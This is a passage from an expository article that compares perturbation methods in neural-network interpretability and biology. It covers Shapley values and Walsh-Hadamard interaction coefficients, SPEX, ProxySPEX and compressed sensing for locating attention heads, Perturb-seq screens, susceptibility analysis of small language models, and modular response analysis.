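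*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies the same analysis to stroke patients, although researchers can't choose which brain regions are damaged together. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* lesions neurons and connections in an artificial network, where the researcher can pick any combination.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended the method to networks with many outputs. They let $v(S)$ be a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and applied the formula to each number separately. This gives each component a "Shapley Mode", a map of its contribution to every part of the output. In a network that generates faces, they used these maps to group filters that contributed to the same parts of the image. Removing a group that contributed to the teeth produced faces that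 smiled with closed lips.

Their largest test was on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight blocks called experts, and the model uses two of them for each token. The researchers sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, which requires up to 256,000 different ablated models, and the computation took almost nine days on one GPU. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts did about as much damage as removing a single top-ranked one.

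A sample of 1,000 orders can be enough. In simulated brain networks, *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* found a correlation of 1 between results from 1,000 orders and results from 10,000. Individual contributions also don't reveal redundancy, a more basic problem that Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. If any one of ten experts is enough for a task, each gets a tenth of the credit. All ten may rank below an expert of modest importance, even though removing them together would ruin performance on the task.

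### Writing interactions as coefficients

The Walsh-Hadamard transform keeps the information that the Shapley value discards. It converts the performance of all $2^n$ subsets into $2^n$ coefficients, one for each set of parts $T$:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_S (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S), \qquad v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

Here $|S \cap T|$ is the number of parts that $S$ and $T$ share, so each term is added if that number is even and subtracted if it is odd. For example, when either head is enough, the coefficient for the pair is $\frac{1}{4}(0 - 1 - 1 + 1) = -\frac{1}{4}$.

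| Coefficient | Either is enough | Both are necessary | Contributions add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | ¾ | ¼ | ½ |
| A | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| B | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| A and B | −¼ | +¼ | 0 |

The first coefficient is the average performance over all subsets. A single head's coefficient is minus half the average change in performance from adding that head. This average change is ½ in all three cases. The pair's coefficient is negative for heads that back each other up, positive for heads that need each other, and zero for heads that do not interact.

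A conversion formula in Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, explains why the Shapley value misses this difference. It depends only on the coefficients of sets with an odd number of parts:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T \ni i,\; |T| \text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

In the two-head model this is $-2 \times -\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{2}$, whatever the coefficient of the pair.

Biologists use the same transform to describe how mutations combine in a protein. Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, studied a blue and a red fluorescent protein that differ by 13 mutations. They made all $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ combinations and measured how brightly each one glowed. Only 260 of the transform's 8,192 coefficients were statistically significant, some involving as many as seven mutations. These 260 alone reproduced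 the measurements with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The 48 most useful coefficients gave an $R^2$ of 0.94, while all the single and pairwise coefficients, nearly twice as many, gave only 0.87.

Poelwijk and colleagues then tested whether they could have found the important coefficients by measuring far fewer variants. Using compressed sensing on a random 6% to 11% of the variants, they accurately estimated the largest coefficients and predicted the brightness of the remaining variants.

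In *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* (2021), Aghazadeh, Nisonoff and colleagues found similar sparsity in four sets of bacterial fitness measurements, where the top five coefficients explained more than 80% of the variance. The engineer Kannan Ramchandran, a co-author, later worked on SPEX and ProxySPEX, which estimate sparse Walsh-Hadamard expansions for language models. His work on both links the fields more directly than a borrowed word like "knockout" does, although the algorithms come from signal processing and coding theory.

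### How SPEX and ProxySPEX save runs

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks words or sentences in a prompt rather than heads in a model, but the mathematics is the same. The masks are chosen so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and the measurements give the sum of the coefficients in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. The method then has to identify which set of parts that coefficient belongs to.

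To do this, SPEX repeats the runs with a chosen group of parts switched, so that masked parts become unmasked and vice versa. The coefficient changes sign if its set has an odd number of parts in the switched group, and stays the same otherwise.

Suppose there are seven parts, numbered in binary from 001 to 111. In the first repeat, the researcher switches every part whose first digit is 1, and the second and third repeats do the same for the second and third digits. If the large coefficient belongs to part 101, its sign changes in the first and third repeats but not in the second, which matches the part's number. But a coefficient belonging to the pair 001 and 100 would produce the same pattern. SPEX therefore takes its switched groups from an error-correcting code, of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. In the SPEX experiments, the code is long enough to identify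 sets of up to about five parts. Each coefficient it identifies helps to separate the coefficients in bins that still contain several.

Even so, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 parts. ProxySPEX reduces this about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a set of parts has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Butler and colleagues checked this assumption on a task with film reviews and another with captioned images. They took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one part at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting sets also had coefficients among the largest.

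ProxySPEX runs the model with random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For the model in which either head is enough, a tree could first check whether A is intact. If so, it predicts 1. If not, it predicts 1 if B is intact and 0 otherwise. The tree represents the interaction by using B only when A is not intact. An exact formula converts the trees into Walsh-Hadamard coefficients, and about 200 of these were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on the same two tasks. The trees did much worse in simulations with interactions among five parts and no effects from smaller sets.

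### Interactions between heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They chose three groups of three layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model, and treated the 96 heads in each group as the parts. For each of 5,000 random subsets of heads, they set the outputs of the other heads in the group to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. This took about two and a half hours per group on one GPU.

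The researchers used the results to choose which heads to keep in a smaller model. On the 111 remaining questions, models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with the lasso, which ignores interactions, and more accurate than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Accounting for interactions therefore helped on new questions.

In deeper layers, interactions accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy, and most of the increase came from heads in the same layer. The experiment's design may have contributed to this. After removing heads, the researchers scaled up the layer's output to compensate, so when half the heads were gone, the others counted double. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many others in its layer were missing, which is itself an interaction. They did this at every depth, so the scaling can explain the increase only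 if later layers are more sensitive to it. Measuring accuracy rather than logits can also create interactions. The trend comes from nine of the 32 layers in one model, tested on one subject.

### Locating heads without modelling interactions

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* takes the opposite approach and treats all interactions as noise. For each random mask $i$, it models accuracy as

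$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if the mask ablates head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the effect of ablating that head. The lasso then picks out the few heads with large effects. On school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the top five heads from 100 evaluations lowered accuracy by 48.4 percentage points. Ablating each of the 1,024 heads separately and choosing the five most harmful gave 47.9 points.

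The researchers also compared their method with ProxySPEX, again by ablating the five heads that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | Fall on school mathematics | Fall on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | 41.9 points | 61.2 points |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 points | 61.2 points |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 points | 46.1 points |

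Compressed sensing did about as well as ProxySPEX with fewer evaluations, even though it searched the whole model. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of the evaluations that Butler and colleagues used for a group of this size, but it searched only layers 14 to 16, which contain the two most important heads, 16.21 and 15.13. Ablating just these two lowers accuracy by 35 points. The results also vary a lot between runs. In another test with 300 evaluations, ablating the heads chosen by compressed sensing lowered accuracy by an average of 52.4 points, so the 0.8-point gap between the methods is weak evidence that either is better.

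The number of evaluations also excludes those needed for tuning. The researchers recommend trying every combination of mask count (100, 200 or 300) and share of heads ablated (1%, 2% or 5%). Using new masks for each combination takes 1,800 evaluations, more than ablating each head once.

Most importantly, a method can do well on the test by finding heads that matter individually, which doesn't require a model of interactions. Compressed sensing would probably miss two heads that back each other up. For the mathematics task, the researchers settled on 100 masks that each ablated 2% of the heads. A mask has about a $0.02^2$, or 1 in 2,500, chance of removing both heads of a particular pair, so the chance that at least one of the 100 masks does so is only about 4%. If none does, both heads look useless. ProxySPEX removes about half the heads in its group each time, so 5,000 masks would remove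 the same pair together about 1,250 times, but it measures their interaction in a badly damaged model.

### When sparsity is a safe assumption

The sparsity assumption is fairly safe when a researcher wants a shortlist of strong individual effects, because mistakes are easy to catch with one more evaluation that ablates the chosen heads. It's much less safe for ruling out the other heads. Even with 300 evaluations, compressed sensing recovered only about half of the five heads that did the most damage when ablated separately.

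Whether a system looks sparse also depends on how the researcher describes it. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) gives an example of two mutations that produce a working protein only together, like the two heads that are both necessary. When effects are measured from the original protein, the mutations have no individual effects and one interaction of size 1. Averaging over all the combinations instead gives four coefficients of size ¼, and both descriptions fit the data exactly. In the fluorescent protein, Poelwijk and colleagues found sparsity when they averaged effects, but not when they measured them from a single starting variant.

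The reverse is true for redundant heads. If any one of the three name movers and eight backups in GPT-2 small were enough to produce the right name, an expansion around the intact model would need only one interaction term, for the loss of all eleven heads. The Walsh-Hadamard expansion would need 2,047 coefficients besides the average, each of size 1/2,048, so none would be large. Kang and colleagues still prefer the Walsh-Hadamard expansion because expansions around a fixed reference tend to amplify noise.

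Sparsity also differs from simplicity. The fluorescent protein has few important coefficients, but some involve many mutations. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* reports that single and pairwise effects explain almost everything in a protein that controls gene expression, but a large share of those effects matter. A method that assumes sparsity could fail on the transcription factor, and one that considers only pairs would do worse on the fluorescent protein.

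Biologists also disagree about how common complex interactions are. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* that most studies overestimate them by measuring every effect from one reference protein, which lets noise build up. Dupic and colleagues reply that many of the original studies used regression, which already averages over many variants, and that the two approaches fit exactly the same landscape. They seem to be right about the equivalence, since they prove that each set of coefficients can be converted into the other. The remaining disagreement is partly about what the coefficients mean.

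The usual check is to predict the results of new random masks, as Butler and colleagues do for their prompt experiments. This check works well for common combinations but can miss rare ones. In the hypothetical case with eleven redundant heads, a mask that removes half the heads at random removes all eleven in only one of every 2,048 runs on average. A model that always predicted success would be right in every other run, even though it represented none of those heads. To find such backups, a researcher would have to remove the known heads in every run, as in conditional co-ablation, and randomize only the others.

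## Screens that record many responses to each perturbation

Most of the experiments described so far produce one number per perturbation, such as growth or a logit margin. Recording thousands of numbers makes each perturbation more informative. If two knockouts both halve a cell's growth, a biologist can't tell from that alone whether the knocked-out genes have related functions. But if both knockouts also raise the expression of the same 200 genes and lower that of the same 100, the knocked-out genes probably do have related functions.

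*A genome-wide atlas of human cell morphology* explains that genome-wide screens usually measured something simple, such as whether cells survived, while richer measurements were practical for far fewer genes. Perturb-seq, which Yao and colleagues made cheaper by pooling, largely avoids this trade-off.

### From a dish of cells to a matrix

A Perturb-seq experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers make a library of guide RNAs that target different genes, plus control guides that target nothing.
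2. They use viruses to deliver the guides to a large pool of cells, and keep only cells in which a single gene was targeted.
3. After several days, they enclose each cell in a droplet and attach a barcode to its RNA that differs from droplet to droplet.
4. They sequence all the RNA together. The barcodes show which molecules came from the same cell, so the researchers learn which guide the cell received and how strongly it expressed each gene.
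5. They average the cells that share a target gene and compare them with the control cells.

The fourth step was difficult at first because standard single-cell sequencing captures RNA by a tail that guide RNAs lack. According to *High‐Content CRISPR Screening*, the first version of Perturb-seq, published in 2016, solved this by giving each guide a matching barcode that the sequencer could read.

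The result is a matrix with a row for each perturbed gene and a column for each measured gene. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in gene $j$'s expression when gene $i$ is disrupted. Each row is one perturbation's expression profile.

Averaging can hide differences between cells with the same target. *CRISPRing through time* notes that older pooled screens, which sequenced RNA in bulk, could not distinguish a response shared by all the cells from one confined to a few. Perturb-seq keeps each cell's measurements separate, so researchers can check how many of the cells responded.

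### Guilt by association across the genome

*Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) reports a screen that targeted 9,866 genes in K562, a human leukaemia cell line. The screen used CRISPR interference, which knocks down genes without cutting the DNA. This screen and two smaller ones, one of them in another cell line, produced more than 2.5 million usable cells, with a median of over 100 per perturbation. The median knockdown in K562 removed 85.5% of the target gene's RNA.

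About 31% of the perturbations in the main screen significantly changed the cells' overall expression, compared with 1.9% of the controls. A screen that measured only growth would have missed 771 perturbations that changed expression but hardly affected growth.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between every pair of profiles from the 1,973 perturbations with the strongest effects. This gave almost two million comparisons, none of which required knocking down two genes at once. Pairs of genes whose proteins belong to the same known complex had a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs. Clustering the profiles produced 64 groups, most of which matched recognizable processes such as copying DNA or building proteins.

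A gene of unknown function that falls into one of these groups probably shares the group's function. To test this, Replogle and colleagues chose ten poorly understood genes whose profiles resembled those of genes needed for one of the two subunits of the ribosome, which builds proteins. Knocking down nine of the ten disrupted ribosome production, and the defect was in the subunit predicted from the profiles. They confirmed the affected subunit with two independent guides, which makes off-target effects an unlikely explanation. This check matters because the main screen used only one pair of guides for most genes, and about 7.5% of its perturbations also knocked down a neighbouring gene.

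Another gene of unknown function, *C7orf26*, had a profile like those of three members of Integrator, a protein complex that helps process RNA. This similarity led the researchers to look for a physical connection, which they established by purifying a stable complex of all four proteins. They proposed renaming the gene *INTS15*.

### Why similar profiles don't show a direct connection

Suppose genes A and B each help keep gene T active, and T raises the expression of 100 other genes. Knocking down A or B lowers the expression of the same 100 genes, although neither A nor B affects the other. If instead A activates B and B activates T, the two profiles are again almost identical, except that knocking down A also lowers the expression of B. A biologist who compares whole profiles could easily overlook that one difference, so separating direct from indirect effects requires other methods.

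Genes can cause a similar change through separate mechanisms. Knocking down either *PTPN1* or *KDM1A* pushed K562 cells to develop towards the same type of blood cell. Knocking down both pushed them much further, so Replogle and colleagues concluded that the genes probably act in different ways. Conversely, members of the same complex can have different profiles. The profiles of Integrator's 14 core members fell into several groups, which largely matched the known structural parts of the complex.

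Researchers still use similarity to build networks. *Incorporating Contextual Information into KGWAS for Interpretable GWAS Discovery* (2026) connects two genes if the absolute cosine similarity of their responses in the K562 data exceeds 0.5, and assumes that such genes are functionally associated. Genes with opposite effects are also connected because the method uses the absolute value. Replacing a much denser set of gene relationships with these edges did not make the method worse at finding genetic variants linked to blood traits. This is evidence that the edges carry useful information about function, but they could be just as useful if the connected genes never affected each other.

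A response shared by many perturbations can also hide the differences between them. Replogle and colleagues found that damage to different parts of the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, caused much the same stress response in nuclear genes. They trained a classifier to identify which mitochondrial complex had been damaged. It was right 25% of the time using thousands of nuclear genes, but 64% of the time using only the 13 protein-coding genes in the mitochondria's own DNA. *Scalable in vivo cardiac functional genomics with compressed AAV-Perturb-seq*, which covers 585 knockouts in mouse hearts, also reports a common mitochondrial response.

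The groups also depend on the cell type. The relationships between profiles were similar in K562 cells after six and eight days (correlation 0.82), but less so between K562 and the other cell line (0.37).

### Perturbing the data instead of the components

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply guilt by association to neural networks, using changes in the data as perturbations. They examine how each component would respond if a particular token followed a particular context slightly more often. Components that respond similarly across many tokens probably work together. Changing the data is more like exposing cells to many different drugs than knocking out their genes.

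Retraining the model for every token would take far too much compute, so the researchers estimate the response from small random changes to the trained weights. Let $L(w)$ be the model's average loss with weights $w$, and let $\ell_{xy}(w)$ be its loss on token $y$ in context $x$. An algorithm samples weights near the trained ones, $w^*$, with probability roughly proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$. It therefore samples low-loss weights more often, and a larger constant $n\beta$ makes this bias stronger.

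Giving the chosen token a small extra share $h$ of the data changes the average loss by $h(\ell_{xy} - L)$. This multiplies the probability of each set of weights by about $1 - n\beta h(\ell_{xy} - L)$, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average of any quantity $\phi$ then shifts by $-n\beta h\,\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\, \ell_{xy} - L]$. Dividing by $n\beta h$ gives the susceptibility of component $C$ to the token:

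$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big], \qquad \phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*).$$

Only the weights of $C$ vary in $\phi_C$, so $\phi_C$ measures how much changing $C$ damages the model overall. The susceptibility compares that damage with the change in the loss on one token.

If the susceptibility is negative, changes to the component that harm the model overall tend to harm its prediction of this token even more, and Baker and colleagues say that the component "expresses" the token. If it is positive, changes that harm the model overall tend to make the token more probable, and they say that the component "suppresses" it. Here is a made-up example with three equally likely settings of one head's weights.

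| Setting of the head | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss on token 1 | Rise in loss on token 2 | Rise in loss on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small change | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Larger change | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.67 | +1.33 | +0.33 |

The head helps to predict token 1 and opposes token 2, which matches the signs of their susceptibilities. It also helps to predict token 3, since damaging the head raises the loss on that token, but it helps less than average, so the susceptibility for token 3 is positive. "Suppression" can therefore mean merely that a component contributes less to a prediction than to most others.

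Susceptibilities also measure something different from ablation. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between a head's susceptibilities and the changes in loss when they ablated it, and no simple relation between its susceptibilities and its direct effects on the logits. A head that suppresses a token, as they define suppression, need not resemble the negative heads in GPT-2 small, which directly lower a name's logit.

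### Recovering a known circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Earlier work had identified its induction circuit, which consists of two induction heads in the second layer and three heads in the first. Two of the first-layer heads attend to the previous token and one attends to the current token.

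The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text, including code, patents and emails. For each layer, they made a matrix with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the pattern across heads that accounts for the most variation between tokens, followed by the pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

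The first component accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. All the heads in a layer responded in the same direction, with word endings generally at one extreme and word beginnings at the other. Baker and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the model divides text into words.

The way they calculate susceptibilities may contribute to this dominance. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. They calculate the second term by multiplying the head's average damage by the token's average relative loss, which they take from samples where all the model's weights vary. Since the token's average is the same for every head, this term has the same pattern across tokens for every head, apart from scale.

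The second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads. The five circuit heads had positive weights in this component, and the other eleven had negative weights. Among the tokens, it separated repeated sequences from word endings. If the signs were random, a component would separate the circuit correctly in one layer only about once in 128 tries. The researchers found the same separation in all four versions of the model they trained from different starting points.

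This is good evidence that coordinated responses can reveal a real circuit. It also shows that a component's share of variance is a poor guide to its importance, because a researcher who kept only the first component would have missed the circuit. The clean separation depends on analysing the layers separately. When *Embryology of a Language Model* combined the two layers in one matrix, the second component mostly separated one layer from the other. The circuit heads still stood out within each layer, but their signs no longer identified them.

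### A fin made of spaces

*Embryology of a Language Model* also looks for previously unidentified structures. It treats each token in its context as a point with 16 coordinates, one susceptibility per head, and plots the points with UMAP. This algorithm maps the points into two or three dimensions, keeping each one close to its nearest neighbours in the original space as far as possible. The result looks like a long, thin snake because the first component accounts for 95.2% of the variance in the combined matrix.

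The snake has a fin on its back, made up of spaces and similar tokens that follow a run of other spaces. Tokens further out on the fin generally have more spaces before them, sometimes hundreds. The fin appeared in all four training runs. The researchers suggest that the model has developed a structure for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them.

UMAP can create shapes that aren't in the data. It distorts distances between groups that lie far apart, tends to spread points evenly even when their density varies, and can produce false clusters when the neighbourhood size is set too small. The researchers therefore redrew the map with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of 8,000, and ignored any shape that did not appear in every map. They also averaged the original susceptibilities for each number of preceding spaces, without using UMAP, and found that the averages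 changed with that number.

The model's responses depend on how many spaces came before, but the evidence that it counts them is much weaker. Another space may simply become easier to predict as a run gets longer, and a head could register this by averaging over recent tokens. The researchers have not yet explained the mechanism. A natural next experiment would be to ablate or patch heads and measure the effect on predictions within runs of spaces. The fin may also be prominent because the model's tokenizer often treats single spaces as separate tokens.

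### Hundreds of clusters in Pythia

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and used UMAP only for illustration. They calculated the susceptibilities of 32 model components to 780,000 tokens in context. The first principal component accounted for 71% of the variance, so they removed it before looking for clusters.

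Subtracting a shared average can change how similar two sets of responses appear. Suppose four heads respond to one token with 11, 11, 9 and 9, and to another with 9, 9, 11 and 11. The cosine similarity of these responses is 0.98, so the tokens look almost identical. Subtracting the average of 10 leaves 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, −1, 1, 1, which are exact opposites.

Gordon and colleagues then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for clusters with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a cluster's links that leave it. They found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one for formatting text. Others combine different tokens with the same function, such as the letters "h", "u" and "y" when they are variables after a multiplication sign. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described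 more than 90% of the examples.

About half the clusters (259) had a matching sparse autoencoder feature. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens, and nearly all the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so this is evidence that two different methods find some of the same patterns.

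The clusters also stayed together in five larger models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where their conductance was well below 1, the value for random groups of tokens. However, a new search in each larger model found only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder and distances become noisier as models grow. Cost is less of an obstacle, since Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on all 384 attention heads of the largest model.

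Stability across models does not by itself show that the clusters reflect internal mechanisms. Opening brackets in multiple-choice questions appear in similar text, so almost any competent model might respond to them alike. Gordon and colleagues tested whether the susceptibilities depend on how the model's loss changes around its trained weights. When they perturbed the weights with plain random noise instead of favoring low-loss weights, the number of clusters fell to 288, and the map no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. Another useful test would be to cluster the tokens from the text alone and check whether those groups are just as stable across models.

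Clustering the rows of a Perturb-seq matrix groups parts of the cell, because each row belongs to a gene. The rows of a susceptibility matrix belong to tokens instead, so the 510 clusters group inputs that affect the model in similar ways. To find groups of components, researchers have to compare the columns, as Baker and colleagues did with the induction circuit.

### Disabling every feature in one layer

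Kendiukhov's single-feature ablations in Geneformer are a closer counterpart of Perturb-seq. He ablated each of the 4,065 regularly active features in one layer and recorded how the features in three later layers changed. The inputs were expression profiles of K562 cells from the experiment by Replogle and colleagues.

He drew an edge from one feature to another if the standardized effect was larger than 0.5 and reasonably consistent. This gave 1,393,850 edges, about 2.5% of those possible. The median feature had 284 edges, while 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000. The largest of these hubs had 2,138 edges and was related to reducing gene expression.

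Kendiukhov suggests that the hubs are bottlenecks through which much of the model's information must flow. The counts give only modest support for this. Each hub has between 1,000 and 2,138 edges, so the 72 hubs account for only 5% to 11% of all edges. A feature can also affect many others slightly without mattering much to the output. The edges are total effects, so a single strong influence on the next layer could produce hundreds of edges in later layers. To test whether the hubs are bottlenecks, a researcher could ablate them together and compare the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from ablating equally active features that have fewer edges.

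The screen shows why it is risky to study only features with known meanings. Eight of the 20 largest hubs (40%) matched no known biological pathway, and an earlier screen, which was limited to 30 features chosen for their clear biological labels, would have excluded them. But unlabelled features were not especially likely to be hubs, since they made up 46% of all the features tested.

The screen used 20 cells per feature, compared with 200 in the earlier screen, so it could miss weak effects. It also recorded only three later layers instead of twelve.

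Kendiukhov counted the edges in each row but did not compare the rows with one another. Comparing them would be the direct equivalent of the method Replogle and colleagues used for unknown genes, and it would need no new ablations because the features' effects are already recorded. If an unlabelled hub changed the same later features as several features related to cell division, it would be a good candidate for a role in representing cell division. A researcher could then test this prediction on cells at different stages of division.

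## Recovering direct connections from perturbation responses

A Perturb-seq matrix shows total effects, including those that pass through other genes. Biologists need the direct effects to draw a gene regulatory network, because drawing an arrow for every total effect would produce far too many arrows. In a chain of ten genes where each acts only on the next, there are 9 direct effects and 45 total effects.

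Since biologists can't hold all the other genes constant, they have to calculate the direct effects from the total ones.

### Modular response analysis

In 2002, Boris Kholodenko and colleagues introduced modular response analysis (MRA), a method for recovering direct connections from perturbation responses. The biologist divides the network into modules, perturbs each one separately, waits for the cell to settle, and measures how much every module has changed. A module can be a single gene or protein, or a group of molecules that affects the rest of the network through one measured quantity.

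Kahn, in *Introduction to Modular Response Analysis*, derives the method from the rate at which each module changes. If $x_i$ is the activity of module $i$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_1, \dots, x_n, p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is something the experimenter can alter, such as the rate at which the cell makes protein $i$. The biologist doesn't know the function $f_i$, but does know that $p_i$ acts directly on module $i$ alone. In a steady state nothing changes, so $f_i = 0$ both before and after a perturbation.

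Now let the experimenter change $p_k$ slightly. For every other module $i$, the rate $f_i$ must return to 0, so the influences of all the changed modules on it have to cancel:

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{dx_j}{dp_k} = 0 \qquad (i \neq k).$$

Two definitions turn this into something useful. The total response $R_{ik} = d \ln x_i / dp_k$ is the relative change in module $i$ when the experimenter perturbs module $k$, which is measurable. The direct effect is

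$$r_{ij} = -\frac{x_j}{x_i}\,\frac{\partial f_i / \partial x_j}{\partial f_i / \partial x_i},$$

the relative change in module $i$ per relative change in module $j$, with all other modules fixed and module $i$ free to settle. This formula makes $r_{ii} = -1$. Dividing the previous equation by $-x_i\,\partial f_i/\partial x_i$ gives $\sum_j r_{ij} R_{jk} = 0$, or

$$R_{ik} = \sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij} R_{jk} \qquad (i \neq k).$$

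In words, a module responds to a distant perturbation only through the modules that act on it directly.

These equations mean that the matrix product $rR$ is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. So $r = -D R^{-1}$ for some diagonal matrix $D$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse of $R$. Since every diagonal entry of $r$ is −1, each entry of $D$ must be 1 divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of $R^{-1}$. The result is

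$$r = -\big[\mathrm{diag}(R^{-1})\big]^{-1} R^{-1},$$

where $\mathrm{diag}$ keeps the diagonal of a matrix and sets the rest to zero.

The diagonal factor also means we don't need to know how strong each perturbation was. If one perturbation is twice as strong as intended, its column of $R$ doubles, the matching row of $R^{-1}$ halves, and dividing by that row's diagonal entry cancels the difference. The method can't determine how fast a module reacts, though. *Network reconstruction based on quasi-steady state data* (Sontag, 2007) points out that multiplying $f_i$ by a constant doesn't change the steady state.

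### A chain of three genes

In a made-up chain, a 1% rise in A directly raises B by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in B directly raises C by 0.8%. The total effect of A on C is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. If we scale each perturbation so that its target changes by 1, the total responses are

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns stand for perturbing A, B and C, and the rows for the responses of A, B and C. The inverse is

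$$R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = -R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-left entry has gone from 0.4 to 0, so MRA correctly reports that A has no direct effect on C.

If the biologist neither measures nor perturbs B, only two rows and two columns remain:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

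Now a direct effect of 0.4 appears, although A never touches C.

This is a mistake if the biologist takes the arrow to mean physical contact, but 0.4 is the right number for a network that contains only A and C. Sontag considers it one of MRA's main advantages that the parts inside a module can go unmeasured. In general, when the hidden parts have also settled, MRA draws an arrow wherever a path runs from one measured part to another through hidden parts alone. A hidden confounder that raises both A and C adds no arrow, because perturbing A doesn't change the confounder.

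### What happens when the assumptions fail

MRA assumes small perturbations that each act on a single module, a system at steady state, modules that are insulated from one another, and little measurement noise. In its best-known success, Santos and colleagues (2007) studied the signalling chain in which the protein Raf activates MEK and MEK activates ERK. They used RNAi to reduce each protein in rat cells and found different feedback under two growth factors, EGF and NGF. Kahn notes that under NGF, a positive feedback loop gives the chain two stable states.

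That study already broke the assumption that the cells have settled, because the researchers measured the response to EGF at its peak, after five minutes. Sontag proved that this is acceptable, because the derivation only requires the rate of change to be zero, as it momentarily is at a peak. But the hidden parts must also have stopped changing at that moment, and there is no reason to expect the method to work if they haven't.

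Small perturbations give more accurate results when there is no noise, but noise can swamp the responses to them. In a noise-free simulation of a two-gene network, Sontag found errors of under 5%, under 9% and about 15% for perturbations of 25%, 50% and 100%. Borg, Colinge and Ravel (2023), in *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem*, simulated six molecules from the Raf–MEK–ERK chain. Without noise, strong perturbations gave the largest errors, and some connections that did not exist received clearly non-zero values. With noise, perturbations of 1% gave huge errors, and stronger ones reduced the errors up to a point. Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods on Modular Response*, recommend large perturbations even for a strongly non-linear system.

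Noise does so much damage because inverting a matrix can amplify small errors. With the perturbations scaled as before, the direct effect of A on C in any network of three modules is

$$r_{CA} = \frac{R_{CA} - R_{CB}R_{BA}}{1 - R_{AB}R_{BA}}.$$

If A and B influence each other so strongly that $R_{AB} = R_{BA} = 0.95$, the denominator is 0.0975. An error of 0.02 in $R_{CA}$ then becomes an error of about 0.2 in the direct effect. The denominator is also noisy, so it sometimes comes out close to zero. This is probably why Thomaseth and colleagues found that the estimates had heavy tails, meaning extreme values turned up far more often than in a normal distribution.

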